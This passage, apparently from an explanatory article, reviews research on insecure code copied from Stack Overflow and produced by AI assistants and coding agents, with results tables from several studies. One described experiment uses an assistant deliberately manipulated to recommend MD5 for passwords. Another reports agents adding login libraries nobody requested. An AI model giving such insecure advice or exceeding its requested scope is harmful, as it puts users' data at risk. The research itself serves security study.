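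In the task on choosing a TLS version, every insecure solution from the group with warnings came from a snippet clearly marked as insecure. In another task, four insecure solutions used code that the system had wrongly recommended as secure. Other participants combined pieces of secure snippets into insecure code.

### Snippets that change after someone copies them

A warning shown when a developer copies code cannot help if nobody has found the flaw yet. Jallow and colleagues describe a Stack Overflow answer with Java code for handling XML, a common format for structured data. The Apache Lucene-Solr project, which makes search software, had contained the code since January 2012. Years later a commenter pointed out that an attacker could use it to read confidential data. The answer's code was corrected in March 2021, but the project still had the old version when the researchers checked.

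To see how common this is, they compared 1.5 million revised Stack Overflow snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found outdated versions in 2,109 projects and no sign that any project had updated its copy after the snippet changed. Most of the missed changes were harmless, but the researchers confirmed that 43 projects, 2% of those with outdated code, lacked fixes for security flaws or other bugs. This is probably an undercount, because they could recognise a fix only if someone had mentioned it in a comment or an edit note.

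After the researchers reported the problems, the maintainers of 33 of the 43 projects fixed them. This was a far better response than Fahl and colleagues got from app developers in 2013, though these projects were popular and the researchers had chosen them partly because they were still maintained. Jallow, quoted by idw, advised developers to be careful with snippets and, if they use any, to "find a way to remember them".

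Changing snippets are also a problem for research, because a study of Stack Overflow describes the site as it was when the researchers downloaded the data. For *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Sven Bugiel, also of CISPA, repeated six studies and found that some of the results had changed greatly. One study had found insecure code in 9.8% of accepted answers about Python, but the figure was 2.2% with newer data. The precision of another study's tool for finding insecure snippets fell from 91% to 11%. Changes on the site may not explain all of that drop, because when Jallow and Bugiel ran the tool on the original data, it also flagged more than twice as many posts as its makers had reported.

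Fischer's 2017 and 2019 studies were the two whose results held, but the test was limited. Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun the 2017 search, because Fischer's team had published only their labelled snippets and some of the tools no longer worked. They found 2,370 of the 4,019 snippets on Stack Overflow again, including 687 labelled insecure. By September 2023, edits had made only nine of those 687 secure. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the expertise to notice and correct mistakes in encryption code.

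This supports the finding that Stack Overflow contained a lot of insecure security code, and shows that most of the snippets Jallow and Bugiel could trace stayed insecure for seven years. They also counted 24,767 newer answers with tags related to encryption and Java or Android. They infer that the number of vulnerable snippets has probably grown, which assumes that the newer answers are not much safer than the old ones. They did not search any apps, so their replication did not test the 15.4% figure.

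## AI assistants as a new source of copied code

By 2023, many developers who would once have searched Stack Overflow were asking ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside the editor. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) described such assistants as a new source of advice and asked how professionals deal with the security of the assistants' suggestions. Jan Klemmer led the study, and Fahl is the last of its 13 authors. The paper cites both Stack Overflow studies as evidence that online advice can make software less secure.

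The researchers interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024, and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments about programming with AI. All 27 had used ChatGPT and 13 had used Copilot, so the findings describe the tools of 2023 and early 2024.

About half of the interviewees (13 or 14 people on the paper's scale) used assistants in place of search engines and Stack Overflow. One said, "Wherever I would formerly use StackOverflow, I now use OpenAI". Most distrusted the output, but almost all used assistants to write code. They generally read the code before using it, but most were mainly looking for mistakes that would stop it from working, and one did not check security at all. Few had run into a security problem. One of those few said the assistant did not hash passwords unless told to.

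Klemmer and colleagues concluded that the interviewees judged security by whether the code worked. Because assistants often gave them broken code, they suspected that it was insecure too. The researchers hypothesize that, if this is right, developers may stop checking as assistants get better at producing working code, even if the code gets no safer. This is worrying because insecure code can work perfectly, as it does in an app with an empty TrustManager.

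Klemmer's interviewees said they checked AI code carefully and had noticed no harm to security, which did not fit well with earlier experiments. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues found that people using Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote less secure code than people without it and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Klemmer and colleagues inferred that professionals overestimate how well they can check code.

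They may be right, but the comparison is between different groups of people. The interviewees had worked in the industry for 14.6 years on average and were unusually confident in their security skills, while many participants in the experiments were students. The experiments' results also differed on the size of the problem. Sandoval and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, found that people with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs.

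Klemmer and colleagues called for experiments that compare AI assistants with Google and Stack Overflow, as the 2016 study compared earlier sources. A limited search found no experiment that assigned developers to an AI assistant, Stack Overflow or official documentation and compared the security of their code. Other researchers have compared code from AI assistants and Stack Overflow without involving developers, or compared developers with and without an assistant. The search also found no later paper or statement on AI-written code that is identifiably Fahl's.

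### ChatGPT's code next to Stack Overflow's

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, gave Stack Overflow questions to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a model from June 2023) and compared its code with the code in people's answers. They began with 3,739 Java snippets from answers about security, but only 216 compiled. They ended up with 108 pairs in which both ChatGPT's snippet and the human one compiled. They scanned both sets of snippets with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that looks for known kinds of flaw without running the code.

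| CodeQL's findings | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 248 | 302 |
| Snippets with at least one flaw | 87 of 108 | 83 of 108 |
| Weak encryption or hashing | 95 | 122 |
| Hard-coded passwords or keys | 36 | 20 |
| Faulty certificate validation | 13 | 12 |

Hamer and colleagues describe the first row as 20% fewer vulnerabilities for ChatGPT, although 248 is 18% below 302. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treats every flaw as a separate observation, and one Stack Overflow snippet contained 24 flaws. When they compared the two snippets in each pair, they found no significant difference (p = 0.25). The study therefore gives little reason to think either source was safer. They chose questions about security, and the scan also counted faults such as unreachable code, so the high share of flawed snippets is not typical of either source.

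A related worry is that models learn insecure coding patterns from Stack Overflow. Klemmer and colleagues wrote that insecure suggestions are unsurprising when companies train models on code from GitHub and Stack Overflow. They also described a possible vicious cycle in which assistants draw people away from the communities whose posts the next models learn from. Morkonda, Selim and Assal agree in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) that training data inevitably includes vulnerable code, but note that companies may filter out insecure patterns and use human ratings to steer models away from them.

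AI assistants could plausibly be repeating insecure code from Stack Overflow, but none of these researchers traced an insecure suggestion back to a post. Hamer's data allow a rough check. ChatGPT's code had 158 flaws, not counting repeats within a snippet, and about 67 of them also appeared in the human answer to the same question. Most of the flaws were therefore not copied from the paired answer, though ChatGPT could have learned them elsewhere. Even the shared flaws may have come from the question, because the prompt included its full text and any code.

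Unlike a static snippet, an assistant can also notice a flaw in code the developer already has. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested this with 300 Stack Overflow questions containing insecure Python or JavaScript. None of the askers had mentioned security. In half of the threads, someone had replied with a security warning. For the other half, which had no such warning, the researchers disguised the code, for instance by renaming variables, to make the models less likely to recognise it from training.

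| Model | Warned, when people on Stack Overflow had | Warned, when nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

One question came from a developer whose script added stray characters to a list of web addresses. The script also contained `verify=False`, which switches off certificate validation in a popular Python library. All three models correctly explained how to remove the characters, but none mentioned the certificates.

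Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the first set because those threads were in their training data. The flaws that people on Stack Overflow notice may also be easier to spot. When the models did warn, they usually explained the cause, the possible attack and the fix more fully than people on Stack Overflow had. Adding a phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" to the prompt helped somewhat in a trial with 50 questions.

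These rates come from three models from 2023 and 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The test also used code from questions, so it resembles a developer asking for help with their own program more than one who has copied an answer. A warning helps only if the developer acts on it. The researchers examined 69 real conversations in which ChatGPT brought up security first, and the user pursued the subject in only 14.

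### What developers do with an assistant

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most similar to the 2016 certificate task. They recruited 44 professional Java developers through a freelancing site. Each did one task with Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up a TLS connection to a server, which again involved certificate validation. The other was to give a desktop program access to a Gmail inbox without handling the user's password.

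Copilot helped people write working code and slightly reduced some insecure patterns, but it did not significantly improve security. Only two participants considered security in their prompts, even though the researchers had told everyone they would assess it. With 22 people per task in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study compared Copilot plus the web with the web alone, so we can't infer from it how Copilot compares with Stack Overflow or official documentation.

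*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested whether developers would accept insecure advice from an AI assistant. The researchers gave 76 freelancers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three, a manipulated assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an outdated hash function. The researchers also tried security prompts, warnings about the insecure suggestion, and published guidelines. These measures improved awareness, but 32% of the people notified about the insecure advice still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly considering it secure. Warnings next to Stack Overflow snippets had also stopped only some people from using them. The experiment doesn't show how often real assistants recommend MD5, because the researchers made this one suggest it.

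Naiakshina's group also repeated its earlier password-storage experiments with real AI assistants. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report a laboratory study with 21 students in 2023 and an online study with 80 freelancers in 2024. They randomly assigned participants to receive no extra instructions or to be told to use an AI tool, store the passwords securely, or do both. Everyone was free to use AI, and most of those who did chose ChatGPT. If a freelancer submitted a program that stored passwords as plain text, the researchers then asked the freelancer to make it secure.

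| Instruction to 20 freelancers | First stored plain text | Mean score, first version | Mean score, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The scores are out of 7. (The paper's text gives seven people for the last group, but its list of submissions shows six.) Asking for security made a large difference. Of the 40 freelancers who were not asked for it, 32 first stored plain text, compared with 9 of the 40 who were.

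Using AI made almost no difference without a security instruction. Among participants who finished the task in that condition, 17 of the 20 who reported using AI stored passwords in plain text at first, as did 15 of the 18 who reported not using it. In the group that received both a security instruction and an instruction to use AI, all 13 AI users protected the passwords in some way at the first attempt, while six of the seven others stored them in plain text. Yardim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI helps when combined with a security instruction. But they randomised the instructions, not the actual use of AI, and the seven who didn't follow the instruction to use AI may also have paid less attention to the one about security.

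Yardim and colleagues also credit AI with raising scores above those of freelancers in a study done before ChatGPT. This is doubtful for the group with no extra instruction, because three of the four people who protected the passwords on their first attempt said they hadn't used AI. The two studies also recruited on different platforms, years apart.

In the laboratory, the researchers saw students end up with weaker code after ChatGPT had made a good suggestion. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to two students who had received both instructions. They wanted to avoid an external library, one of them after trouble importing it, so they asked for a way to hash passwords without one. ChatGPT then gave them code that applied SHA-256 once, which is much too fast to protect passwords well, and one version also lacked a salt. ChatGPT wrote these less secure alternatives at the students' request, while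 a Stack Overflow reader has to choose from existing posts. Another student, told only to use AI, received an answer that mentioned bcrypt among other suggestions and adopted everything except bcrypt.

### When an agent writes the whole application

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a program, writes its files, installs the libraries it needs and runs it with little human input. The developer mostly writes the instructions and reviews the result. They no longer pick out a snippet, and may never read the line that stores a password or checks a certificate.

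Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent that ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers chose between adding a feature, starting a new project and fixing a bug. The instructions did not mention security, and few or none of the developers mentioned it in their first prompts, although they had just discussed it in the interview. The paper gives the number who did not mention it as 14 in one place and 12 in another.

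Two of the 14 participants caught security problems not mentioned in the task. One noticed that the generated code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent about further security concerns and learned of a risk they hadn't thought of. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. They also report that experience did not predict who would notice problems, but with only two successes the study could hardly have detected such a pattern. Some participants may have been less careful because it was a study. One said he was satisfied with the output but would not have been at work.

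If developers seldom ask for security, a standard paragraph in every prompt could include that request. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested this with 400 web applications, built from 100 specifications by two coding agents: Claude Code, running Anthropic's claude-opus-4-8, and Codex CLI, running OpenAI's gpt-5.5. Each agent built two applications per specification, one from the specification alone and one with an added paragraph of security requirements. The requirements included hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2 and keeping secrets out of the code. Andročec then ran the same set of security scanners on all the applications.

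| Result | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about libraries, total | 198 | 344 |

After adjusting for differences such as the complexity of the applications, Andročec estimated that the paragraph reduced findings by 35%. Most of the reduction was in findings such as missing security headers and cookie settings. The findings are scanner reports, and many are minor or informational. Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them, so an average of 20 findings per application does not mean that each application had 20 exploitable vulnerabilities. The experiment included no applications written by people, so it can't show whether these agents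 write safer code than developers who copy from Stack Overflow.

The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of libraries the agents added, from about three per application to more than six. The agents often treated the security requirements as features to build. Among 38 pairs of applications whose specifications involved no user accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session library, compared with 17 of those without it. The additional libraries led to more warnings about known flaws, although the number of warnings per library did not rise.

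Most of the additional warnings came from a few packages, including one called bcrypt. The flaws were in other packages used to build the library during installation, not in the hashing method itself. Twelve applications used only alternatives that avoid this build step, and none of them had a high-severity library warning. The 67 that used at least one of the affected packages averaged 5.1. Eleven of the 12 applications came from Claude Code, and the agents had chosen the packages themselves. Andročec suggests naming safer packages in the prompt, but hasn't tested that.

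The longer prompt also asked for more functions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the security wording from the effect of the extra functions. Andročec expects security wording to help less when an agent edits an existing project, because earlier code has already set many defaults. He cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for existing projects, in which giving agents hints about vulnerabilities did not solve the security problem.
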